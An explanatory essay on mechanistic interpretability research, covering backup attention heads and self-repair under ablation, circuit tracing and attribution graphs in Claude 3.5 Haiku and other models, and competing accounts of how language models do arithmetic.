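The researchers measure the size of an effect as the variance of the changes in the logits of all possible next tokens, weighting each token by the probability that the intact model gave it. An ablation that raised every logit by the same amount would score zero. The measure needs no list of right answers, and it can detect a backup that affects tokens other than the two names.

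The change in a component's effect on the logits also includes interactions among larger groups. If each of three heads could supply the 3 logits, the effect of removing the third grows from 0 to 3 once the other two are gone, even though every pair has an interaction of zero. Gong and colleagues prove that the change always equals the sum of the interactions of every order between the component and the primary set. In GPT-2 small, the larger groups mattered little. A version that added up only the pairwise interactions did almost as well, but it took 567 runs instead of 283.

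They tested the method on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They used the three name movers as the primary set and ranked the other 141 heads, which included the eight known backups. They scored each ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random ordering gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| How each head's effect is estimated | Intact model | Name movers missing | Growth between the two |
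|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating the head | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| Gradient × output | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| Gradient × output, corrected for cancelling routes | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

The last column has the highest value in every row, including the two that use gradients. The main weakness of gradient attribution on this task is therefore that researchers usually apply it only to the intact model.

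Since only eight of the 141 heads are backups, a ranking can have a high ROC-AUC and still place many other heads near the top. Conditional co-ablation ranked four of the known backups in its top eight and six in its top twenty. The best gradient ranking of the intact model had none in its top eight.

The result depends on removing the right heads, not just on how much damage the removal does. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. When these sets were used as the primary set, the score for finding the backups fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. A researcher therefore has to know the primary set beforehand, and can't use this method to find it.

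Other results from the same study suggest that the backups are easier to find in the intact model than the proof implies. With nothing ablated, ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name movers scored 0.93. Ranking them by how much they attend to "Mary" from the last word scored 0.96, though this requires knowing the task. However, observing the intact model doesn't show whether a head that resembles a name mover will compensate when the name movers are ablated.

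### Filling the gap in a circuit

Finding the backups should also make a circuit more complete. Gong and colleagues measured this with a narrower version of Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, which tests only the removal of the name movers:

incompleteness = |(fall in the full model) − (fall in the circuit)|

Each fall is the drop in the logit difference after that removal.

Without any backup heads, the circuit had an incompleteness of 0.47. Adding the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest reduced it to 0.24, slightly better than the 0.30 achieved by adding the eight known backups. Adding eight random heads gave 0.50.

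But a low incompleteness value doesn't show that the added heads are the right ones, because the formula compares two numbers and unrelated heads can bring them closer together. Adding heads chosen only for their large effect once the name movers were missing reduced incompleteness further, to 0.18, although ranking heads this way was much worse at finding the known backups.

The researchers therefore also removed the selected heads along with the name movers, and compared the result with removing the name movers and the known backups. The logit differences in the two cases were 0.99 apart on average, compared with 1.24 when random heads replaced the selected ones. This is a modest improvement on a task where the intact model's logit difference is only 2.57, though the researchers call it a close match. The selected heads had a larger advantage over random heads on the model's full set of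 next-word predictions, where their discrepancy was about a third as large.

### Lesions that need many heads

Researchers can also search for sets of heads that, when removed together, cause a particular kind of failure. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search in 11 models for failures resembling aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. The researchers asked each model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They then used a classifier, trained mostly on transcripts of people with and without aphasia, to check whether the answer resembled aphasic speech in general or one of two types. Speech in Broca's aphasia is halting and ungrammatical, while speech in Wernicke's is fluent but has little content.

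Removing one head at a time often had no visible effect. In Llama-2-13B-chat, 1,305 of the 1,600 heads could each be removed without changing a word of the Cinderella story, but removing 101 heads together reduced it to a few broken phrases. Across all models, tasks and targets, the search succeeded in 54 of 66 cases.

Much of this pattern comes from the search procedure, so it isn't necessarily a large-scale version of heads A and B. The researchers ranked the heads by the effect of removing each one alone, then added them to the lesion in that order until the classifier gave the target type a probability above 0.5. The search would have stopped at one head if that had been enough, so a lesion of many heads could arise only where no single head was. They then put heads back for as long as the probability stayed above 0.5, so nearly every head left in the lesion is needed to keep the probability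 above that threshold.

The number of heads is also partly an artifact of the search. Heads that changed nothing by themselves had equal scores, so the procedure added them in order of their position in the model. One set in Llama-2-7B-chat grew to 740 heads, of which more than 560 were tied, before pruning reduced it to 276. The logits may also have changed even when the story didn't, since the models always chose the highest-scoring token.

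Restoring one head at a time is a better test of whether the heads can replace one another. In the example of A and B, restoring either brings back the full advantage. The researchers restored single heads while the model read the prompt. For the median lesion, this stopped the answer from counting as the target type for 83% of the heads. However, the classifier labelled 80% of the resulting answers as machine-like garble and only 13% as normal speech. So the heads in these lesions are not simply duplicates, any one of which could replace the others. The researchers describe the heads of a lesion as a circuit that acts together. Another possibility is that setting dozens of heads to zero leaves the model in such an unnatural state that one more change shifts it into a different one.

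### Has an ability really been removed?

These results limit what an ablation can show, whether or not it has an effect. If removing a part has no effect, the part may still be one of several that can do the same job, so a researcher would have to remove the others as well before calling it irrelevant.

Even when removing a part has an effect, the model may still have the ability. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and all eight known backups, about half of the logit difference remained, and the model's accuracy was still 71%. When they instead removed the name movers and eight heads from the best gradient ranking, accuracy fell to 18%. But random guessing between the two names would give about 50%, so a model that is wrong 82% of the time must still be distinguishing them, even though it now tends to choose the wrong one.

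The effect of damage on one prompt may also not appear on others. The aphasia lesions impaired the models widely, reducing the median number of correct answers on a short language test from 8.5 to 4 out of 15. But the lesions that caused Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia on one story caused the same type in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts. Someone who tested only the original prompt would have thought that the heads controlled a specific language ability.

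This matters for machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model, and for knowledge editing, which tries to replace particular facts. Some methods first look for the parts responsible and then change only those. If they search only the intact model, they can miss parts that would take over after the change. Gong and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis can make a behaviour seem removed when the model still produces it by another route, and suggest that looking for such routes could reduce false claims of removal.

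They did not test any unlearning or editing method, so their results don't show how often this happens. Methods that retrain the whole model might also change the backups, and a backup for copying names may tell us little about how a model stores a fact or a dangerous skill. Someone who changes a few selected parts can still apply the same check by treating those parts as the primary set and looking for components whose effect has grown. They can then add any they find to the set and search again, since removing the first backups may increase the effect of others.

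## Do models reach one answer by several routes at once?

Ablation shows how a model behaves after someone has damaged it. To see whether several routes lead to an answer in ordinary use, researchers have to follow the computation in an undisturbed run. Anthropic introduced a method for this in March 2025, called circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing*. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. On many prompts, several routes ran at once, but they often supplied different parts of the answer and so were not redundant.

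### Tracing one answer

A neuron in an MLP layer often responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. Circuit tracing therefore begins by training a second set of units, called features, to imitate the MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer. When its input passes a threshold, it contributes to the imitated output of that MLP layer and all later ones. Training penalises activity, so few features are active at once. The largest set for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6.

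The replacement model, in which these features stand in for the MLP layers, only approximates the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, as fixed error terms. They also hold the attention patterns (the weights that heads give to earlier tokens) and the normalisation factors at their values from the original run. These adjustments guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match doesn't show that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

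With these quantities fixed, the direct effect of a feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

effect of s on t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

The effects arriving at a feature add up to its total input. An attribution graph shows every active feature as a node and every effect as an edge, from the tokens of the prompt to the logits. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They estimate how much each node influences the output along all paths and keep only the most influential nodes. This removes about 90% of the nodes, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Finally, they group features with similar roles by hand.

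The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers test it by changing groups of features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. They often have to push a group to a negative multiple of its normal value, because setting it to zero doesn't change the answer enough. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the features capture each mechanism only partly, but compensation by other parts of the model could have the same effect. Either way, a large effect from reversing a group's signal doesn't prove that the model needs those features.

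### Adding 36 and 59

When the prompt is "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95, and the attribution graph shows two main kinds of route. One estimates the sum. Features for the approximate size of each number feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. Ameisen and colleagues also found a somewhat more precise path that contributes to this estimate. The other works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature for that combination, which feeds features for sums ending in 5. The routes combine in features for sums ending in 95, and at the output.

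Neither route can give the answer alone. If the sum of two numbers below 100 ends in 5, there are 20 possible answers, and an estimate near 92 leaves several neighbouring numbers possible. But any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the last digit picks out 95 without the model having to carry a 1.

In an invented example, the size route adds 2 logits to every number from 88 to 97, and the last-digit route adds 2 to every number ending in 5. Then 95 receives 4 logits, while 92 and 85 receive 2 each. With only the size route, 95 would tie with the nine other numbers in that range, and with only the last-digit route, it would tie with every other number ending in 5.

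The interventions are broadly consistent with this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit route changed but the size route mostly did not. The model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers therefore warn against reading too much into the exact digits. When they suppressed the feature that combines 6 and 9, the model's predictions spread over a range of about five numbers. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of the inputs weakened the size route but not the last-digit route.

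The model needs features for combinations such as 6 and 9 because no single feature can recognise a sum directly from the two numbers. A feature's input is the sum of one term for each number, so

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

If a feature adds a separate input from each number and is active when the total is above a threshold, it can't be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 without also being active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The last two pairs use the same four inputs as the first two, so if both of the first totals are above the threshold, at least one of the others must be too. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore needs input from earlier features that are each active for a smaller set of pairs.

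The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. In a list of references, Haiku predicts that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. Lindsey and colleagues traced this prediction to the addition of 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

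Haiku's explanation of its arithmetic doesn't match these routes. When the researchers asked how it got 95, its answer described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to develop its own methods for doing it.

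Haiku similarly uses separate routes for different parts of the task when it gives the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. Separate groups of features represent the operation (finding an opposite), the word and the language. Lindsey and colleagues replaced one group at a time. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in the language of the prompt, although the synonym features had to be set to six times their usual strength. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot". Changing the language features changed only the language of the answer.

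### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. It could also use a direct association between Dallas and Austin, perhaps learned from similar sentences in training. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both in the same run. In their attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to raise the logit of "Austin". The Dallas features also raise that logit directly.

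Unlike the size and last-digit routes for 36 + 59, these two routes favour the same complete answer, so one might be able to replace the other. Within the two-step route, the features for Texas and the features for naming a capital each supply only part of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

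Suppressing the Dallas features can't separate the two-step route from the shortcut, because both start there. Changing only the intermediate step is more informative. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Any direct association between Dallas and Austin still favoured "Austin", but the altered two-step route outweighed it. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, although some needed stronger interventions.

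This shows that the intermediate step can control the answer, so the model doesn't rely only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The swap can't measure what that link could do by itself, because it adds support for a rival answer as well as removing support for Austin. To measure that, researchers would have to remove the Texas step without pushing the model towards another state.

### Recalling a fact from several partial contributions

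Even a fact that takes one step to recall may depend on several contributions. Before Anthropic introduced circuit tracing, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" in Pythia-2.8b. The prompt has two useful parts, the subject (the Colosseum) and the relation (being in a country). The researchers split each attention head's direct effect into the part that comes from attending to the subject and the part that comes from attending to the relation. They found four kinds of contribution:

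- Subject heads work mainly from the subject and raise the logits of things associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads work mainly from the relation and raise the logits of many possible answers, such as "Italy" and "Spain".
- Mixed heads do both, and usually favour the correct answer.
- MLP layers at the last token raise many possible answers to the relation without favouring the correct one.

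A head counted as a subject head if its average contribution from the subject was more than ten times that from the relation, and as a relation head if the reverse was true.

"Italy" receives the largest total because both the subject and the relation support it. Suppose subject heads add 3 logits to "Italy" and "Rome", and relation heads add 3 to "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then leads each of the others by 3 logits, which makes it about 20 times as likely as either, although neither group of heads alone separates it from both alternatives. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that combining several simple computations like these may be easier for models than learning one longer chain. A small amount of support for wrong answers does little harm, because the softmax function turns a moderate lead in logits into a large lead in probability.

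Some of the strongest evidence comes from heads that promote answers that don't fit the question. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raised the logit of "basketball". The relation heads for capital cities raised the logits of the same cities by similar amounts whichever country the prompt named. Replacing the outputs of the most important relation heads with their outputs from other prompts didn't reduce performance on average, so these heads seem to carry little information about the subject. Other parts of the model could have compensated for the replacement, but the heads' direct effects support the same conclusion.

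Chughtai and colleagues call a computation additive only if its contributions differ from one another, which excludes identical copies that just make the model more confident. Their example is a model that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One rule adds 1 point for divisibility by 2, another adds 1 point for divisibility by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The number 12 scores 0.5, so the model classifies it as divisible by 6, while 4 and 9 each score −0.5 and are rejected. If either rule were removed, every number would score −0.5 or lower, so the model would reject every multiple of 6 but still be right about all other numbers.

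The routes overlap more in factual recall. Subject heads and mixed heads both tend to favour the correct answer, so if one group were lost, the other might still be enough to identify it. The dataset was small and written by hand, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten most likely tokens. They found similar mechanisms in several other models, but early results suggested that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.

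Ameisen and colleagues used circuit tracing on a different model, with 18 layers, and found much the same structure when it completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path ran from "plays" and "sport" to features that support many sports, and another ran from the name to features for basketball. Disrupting either path greatly reduced the logit of "basketball" but had less effect on the other path.

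Researchers can miss part of how a model reaches its answer if they compare only two candidates. Chughtai and colleagues point out that the logit difference Wang and colleagues used can explain why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John", but leaves out whatever makes the model expect a name at all.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

Error terms are the most direct limit, because a route that runs through them would be invisible. Even the largest set of features for Haiku left a normalised error of 21.7% in the imitated MLP outputs. Error terms influence later features in the graph, but researchers can't interpret them or trace where they come from. On one prompt that disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, error terms made up almost all the nodes on the disguised words.

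Holding attention fixed hides a different kind of route, the part that determines where the model attends. For example, Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attends to that word. An induction head attends to it because it follows the earlier "Aunt".

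This limit is especially serious for compensation. A graph with fixed attention would not show how the name movers in GPT-2 small reduce the backup heads' attention to "Mary". Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention patterns fixed in their interventions, so a head can't compensate by attending elsewhere. The answer may therefore seem to depend more on a route than it would if every later component could respond.

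A backup that is completely inactive in the intact run won't appear in the graph. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making these graphs, calculates effects only for features with non-zero activity, error terms and input tokens. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. Other features suppress them when the question is about someone well known, such as Michael Jordan. The researchers found these suppressed features by comparing the Jordan prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", which activated them. They propose a more general search for features that a single ablation would activate. Gong and colleagues later used a similar method to find backup heads.

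We also can't count routes by counting features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version of the method that uses separate features for each layer found a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The usual version merged them into features at the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read but hides any repetition between layers. The method can also split one job among many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found that no feature was active on all twelve.

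Each graph covers only one prompt, and Anthropic estimates that it takes a few hours to understand the circuits in a graph, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these, so their results show that parallel routes exist but not how common they are.

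Researchers using circuit tracing don't always find parallel routes where they expect them. Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to choose the last word of a rhyming couplet when it reached that word, by combining one route for rhyme with another for meaning. In about half of the poems they studied, they instead found features for candidate words, such as "rabbit", that were active before the second line began.

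### Replications in other models

Other groups have since built their own versions of the method, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public one that works with open models. A later joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations describes the results. When Gemma-2-2B, a relatively weak model with about 2 billion parameters, completed "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", features for Texas became active before features for saying "Austin". Other paths led directly from Dallas to Austin, so the combination isn't specific to Haiku.

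*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses features that Goodfire trained for GPT-2 small to trace how the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier research on this task had found neurons that favour years after the starting year and suppress those before it. Some of Goodfire's features raised the logits of large numbers largely regardless of the starting year. One of these could raise the logit of 62 even when the war began in 1790. A different feature was active only for starting years from about 1706 to 1714, and it raised the logits of years from just after 1710 to about 1730.

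Several imperfect rules seem to combine to give a plausible year, but the method itself may produce some of this pattern. The joint report notes that the training penalty on activity encourages features that respond to only a narrow range of inputs. Goodfire also chose its features from a graph for the year 1711, so it was likely to find some that respond mainly to nearby years.

The same doubt applies to rhymes for "bent", where models appear to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with others specific to the rhyme. The joint report leaves open whether the model combines these rules or the method has split up something simpler. It calls attribution graphs "execution traces", meaning they show how a model solved one problem but don't directly reveal a general algorithm.

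Users of the public tools had made more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the joint report, and the library had added Qwen3-4B, a newer open model with 4 billion parameters. Researchers have also extended the method to explain how attention patterns form. But the clearest examples of parallel routes still come from Haiku and smaller models, so they may not represent the much larger models released since.

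### Routes that complete or replace each other

Two routes complement each other if each supplies information the other lacks, and they can replace each other if either alone is enough for the right answer. An attribution graph can suggest which case applies, but testing this requires ablation. The table gives invented values for the right answer's lead, in logits, over the highest-scoring wrong answer. In the first two rows, each route adds 2 logits to every answer it supports. In the third row, a later component adds 2 logits if at least one route sends it a signal.

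| Arrangement | Intact | Without the first route | Without the second route | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each route supports a different set of answers, and only the right one is in both | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each route supports only the right answer | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A later component needs only one of the routes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first row matches the simplified account of 36 + 59. If each route supplies part of the answer, removing one should produce a specific kind of error, such as a number of about the right size with the wrong last digit. The answers 98 and 91 fit that prediction. In the other two rows, the model still gives the right answer without either one of the routes, and fails only when both are removed.

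The first two rows look the same if we measure only the logit of the right answer. In both, removing one route lowers it by 2 and removing both lowers it by 4, so the self-repair figure is zero. But the wrong answers also receive 2 logits in the first row and none in the second. To tell whether routes complete or replace each other, researchers therefore have to measure the logits of the wrong answers too.

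The second row would apply to Dallas if the shortcut supported Austin strongly enough to keep it as the top answer without the Texas step. Training text probably mentions Austin with Dallas far more often than with a small Texan town, so the shortcut might replace the two-step route for Dallas but be useless for the town.

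## Do models solve arithmetic and board games with collections of heuristics?

The direct link from Dallas to Austin is a heuristic, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku it ran alongside a more general two-step route. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found no such general route for arithmetic. They argue that language models instead combine many narrow rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics".

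### Rules in single neurons

Nikankin and colleagues gave four models prompts such as "226 - 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and answers that fit in one token. The table shows each model's accuracy. The smaller models' division scores overstate their ability, because about half of the problems have the answer 0 once the remainder is dropped.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
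|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the network compute the answer. Only about 1.5% of the neurons in each of these MLPs matter much. When researchers kept the 200 most important neurons per layer and mean-ablated the others, the model still solved the problems it had solved before.

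To see what a neuron responds to, they recorded its activity for every pair of numbers. One neuron in layer 24 is most active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. They sorted the neurons into five types of rule:

- Range: a number in the problem, or the result, lies in a certain interval.
- Modulo: it leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 when divided by 5.
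- Digit pattern: it has certain digits in certain places, such as a 5 in the tens place.
- Identical operands: the two numbers are equal.
- Multi-result: the answer to a division is one of two to four unrelated numbers.

To test whether a neuron follows a rule, the researchers count the problems that satisfy the rule, take the same number of problems on which the neuron is most active, and calculate what share of those satisfy the rule. For rules about the result, they also consider how strongly the neuron promotes the right answer. The neuron counts as following the rule if the share is at least 60%, and 91% of the important neurons follow at least one rule. But a neuron can pass even if up to 40% of the problems on which it is most active don't satisfy the rule, so the 91% doesn't measure how much of the neurons' behaviour the rules explain.

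No single rule needs to identify the answer. In an invented example, five rules apply to 226 − 68, and each adds 1 logit to every number that fits it. The rules are that the result lies between 150 and 180, has a 5 in the tens place, is even, leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and ends in 8. The right answer, 158, fits all five rules and receives 5 logits. The highest-scoring wrong answers, such as 168 and 258, fit four rules and receive 4 logits.

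### Removing the rules

Nikankin and colleagues then set all the neurons for one rule to zero and compared accuracy on 100 problems that fit the rule with accuracy on 100 that didn't. On the problems that fit, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It fell less on the others, as expected if each rule supports only its own problems.

The model still solved about two-thirds of the problems that fit the missing rule. The researchers say this is because other rules also support the right answer, and because some neurons don't respond to problems that fit their rule, so removing them has no effect on those problems. Only the first reason involves redundancy, and we can't tell the two apart from accuracy alone.

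In a second test, they removed neurons from all the rules that fit a given problem. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons from rules that didn't fit. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The rules that apply to a problem are therefore necessary as a group, even though the model often still answers correctly without one of them.

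The same model's developers published intermediate versions, which made it possible to study how the heuristics developed during training. Nikankin and colleagues examined the model every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the earliest version with good arithmetic performance, to the end at step 143,000. The final rules appeared gradually. At each stage, neurons that already followed their final rules accounted for an average of 79% of all the heuristic neurons' contribution. Removing the matching neurons severely reduced accuracy throughout, so the rules don't seem to have replaced an earlier mechanism. However, the final Pythia model solves only 30% of these additions, and a model that calculates well might develop differently.

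Nikankin and colleagues also treat the models' mistakes as a sign that the models lack a true algorithm. They found that problems the models got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than problems they got right, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. But a general algorithm working with imprecise quantities would also make mistakes. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites an earlier finding that models' wrong answers to long additions tend to be off by one, because noise pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits.

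### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B, and reached a different conclusion. They used only addition problems with numbers below 100, with instructions in the prompt. GPT-J solved 80.5% of the problems, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these models represent a number partly by its position on several circles. On a circle with period T, the number a is at an angle of 360° × a/T, so numbers that differ by T are at the same point. The models mainly use periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They also represent the number's size along a straight line. Moving round a circle while advancing along a line traces a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the combined representation a generalised helix.

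Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles and subtracting 360° if the total is more than a full turn. The table shows this for 8 + 5.

| Period | Angle for 8 | Angle for 5 | Combined angle | Information about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 216° | 0° | 216° | It leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 288° | 180° | 108° | It ends in 3 |
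| 100 | 28.8° | 18° | 46.8° | It is 13, or 13 plus a multiple of 100 |

The circle with period 100 would be enough if the angles were exact. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error in the angle gives the wrong sum. They are 36° apart on the circle with period 10, which makes the last digit much more reliable.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a problem and then restored the original residual stream at that number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34. When they restored only the helix they had fitted to the stream, the logit rose by 7.21, or 86% as much. Restoring a polynomial fit with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09.

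In their account, attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn that into logits. They call this the Clock algorithm, after a method first found in small networks trained on modular addition. GPT-J still solved 80% of the problems when the researchers mean-ablated all but 1% of its neurons. They then replaced the inputs to the remaining neurons with values from a formula with linear and periodic terms, which preserved roughly 75% of the accuracy that the true inputs gave.

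That is a stricter test than removing neurons, because the formula has to supply values that the model can use. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs combine the helices with identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate this central step in the model. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. They accept that the Clock could be "one method of an ensemble".

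### Can both accounts be right?

The two accounts are largely compatible, because one describes how the residual stream represents numbers and the other describes when individual neurons are active. A neuron whose activity follows the circle with period 10 will be most active on sums with a particular last digit, so the matching procedure would label it a digit-pattern heuristic. A neuron that follows the circle with period 5 would be labeled a modulo heuristic. One that follows the circle with period 100 could be most active on sums with a 5 in the tens place.

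Some neurons fit this translation poorly. A neuron that follows only the circle with period 100 and is active for results from 150 to 180 should also be active from 250 to 280. One neuron in Llama3-8B responds most strongly to multiples of 8, such as 192 and 384, which none of the four circles picks out. The helix also explains less outside addition and subtraction. When Kantamneni and Tegmark tested division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix restored less of the answer than a general-purpose summary of the same size. The heuristics give a looser account than the helix does of adding small numbers, but they cover all four operations.

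Later studies suggest that circular representations are widespread. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found them in six models from three families. But models that share a representation don't necessarily use the same procedure. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that when models are trained from scratch to add, several strategies work if the answer is a single token. The representation a model learns then varies randomly with the optimizer, the method that adjusts its weights.

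In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide the closest link between the two accounts. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. It also represents months on a circle with period 12, so it could have rotated August by six months instead.

The researchers showed this by copying part of the residual stream from one problem into another. When they copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from a months question into an ordinary addition, the model gave the predicted sum over 60% of the time, if answers exactly 100 too high are counted as correct. Such answers make sense if the model uses the circles, since 14 and 114 are at the same point on all of them. The model had often computed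 the right sum even when it named the wrong month.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, which the model uses for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The neurons form separate clusters, each of which computes the sum on a circle with a different period. Each neuron looks like a heuristic on its own because it is active for sums with a certain remainder or digit, but together the neurons carry out one procedure, with the same intermediate quantities on every task. They may not be the whole mechanism, because the researchers had to exaggerate the circles tenfold to change the model's answer by moving the sum round them. The researchers take this as a sign that these features may not fully control later layers.

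Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, also found one set of neurons that serves several kinds of problem, but they describe them as heuristics. They gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as plain arithmetic, Python code and word problems. Llama-3-8B solved 97% of the multiplications in code, 75% in plain arithmetic and 65% in word problems. When it failed on plain arithmetic or a word problem, it might have been using different neurons from those it used to solve problems in code.

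The results point to shared neurons instead. The researchers took about 50 neurons per layer that were important in all three formats and copied their activity from a successful run into a failed run of the same calculation. Among plain arithmetic problems that the model had got wrong, this corrected over 97% of the additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the multiplications. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. But the copied activity comes from layers where the answer is already forming, so copying it may simply supply the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the formats share a final stage, but it doesn't show that the model computes the answer the same way in each.

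According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a unified understanding of how models do arithmetic is still an open problem. Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier that had to answer without writing out any working.

### Overlap or division?

Even if neurons act as heuristics, one may not be able to cover for another. A rule for results from 150 to 180 and a rule for results from 300 to 330 never apply to the same problem, so neither can replace the other. One rule can compensate for another only if both support the same answer on the same problem. Even then, they may supply different information, as the five invented rules for 226 − 68 show.

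| Rules removed | Logits for 158 | Logits for the closest rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Even | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Ends in 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Even, and ends in 8 | 3 | 3 (153) | 0 |
| 5 in the tens place | 4 | 4 (168) | 0 |
| Between 150 and 180 | 4 | 4 (258) | 0 |

An even number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 must end in 8, so those two rules together duplicate the rule about the last digit. No rules duplicate the ones about the tens place and the range. Similarly, in the helix account, the circles with periods 2 and 5 together determine the last digit, so they could make up for the loss of the period-10 circle, but no combination of these three circles could replace the period-100 circle. A general procedure for addition can therefore be partly redundant without having a complete backup.

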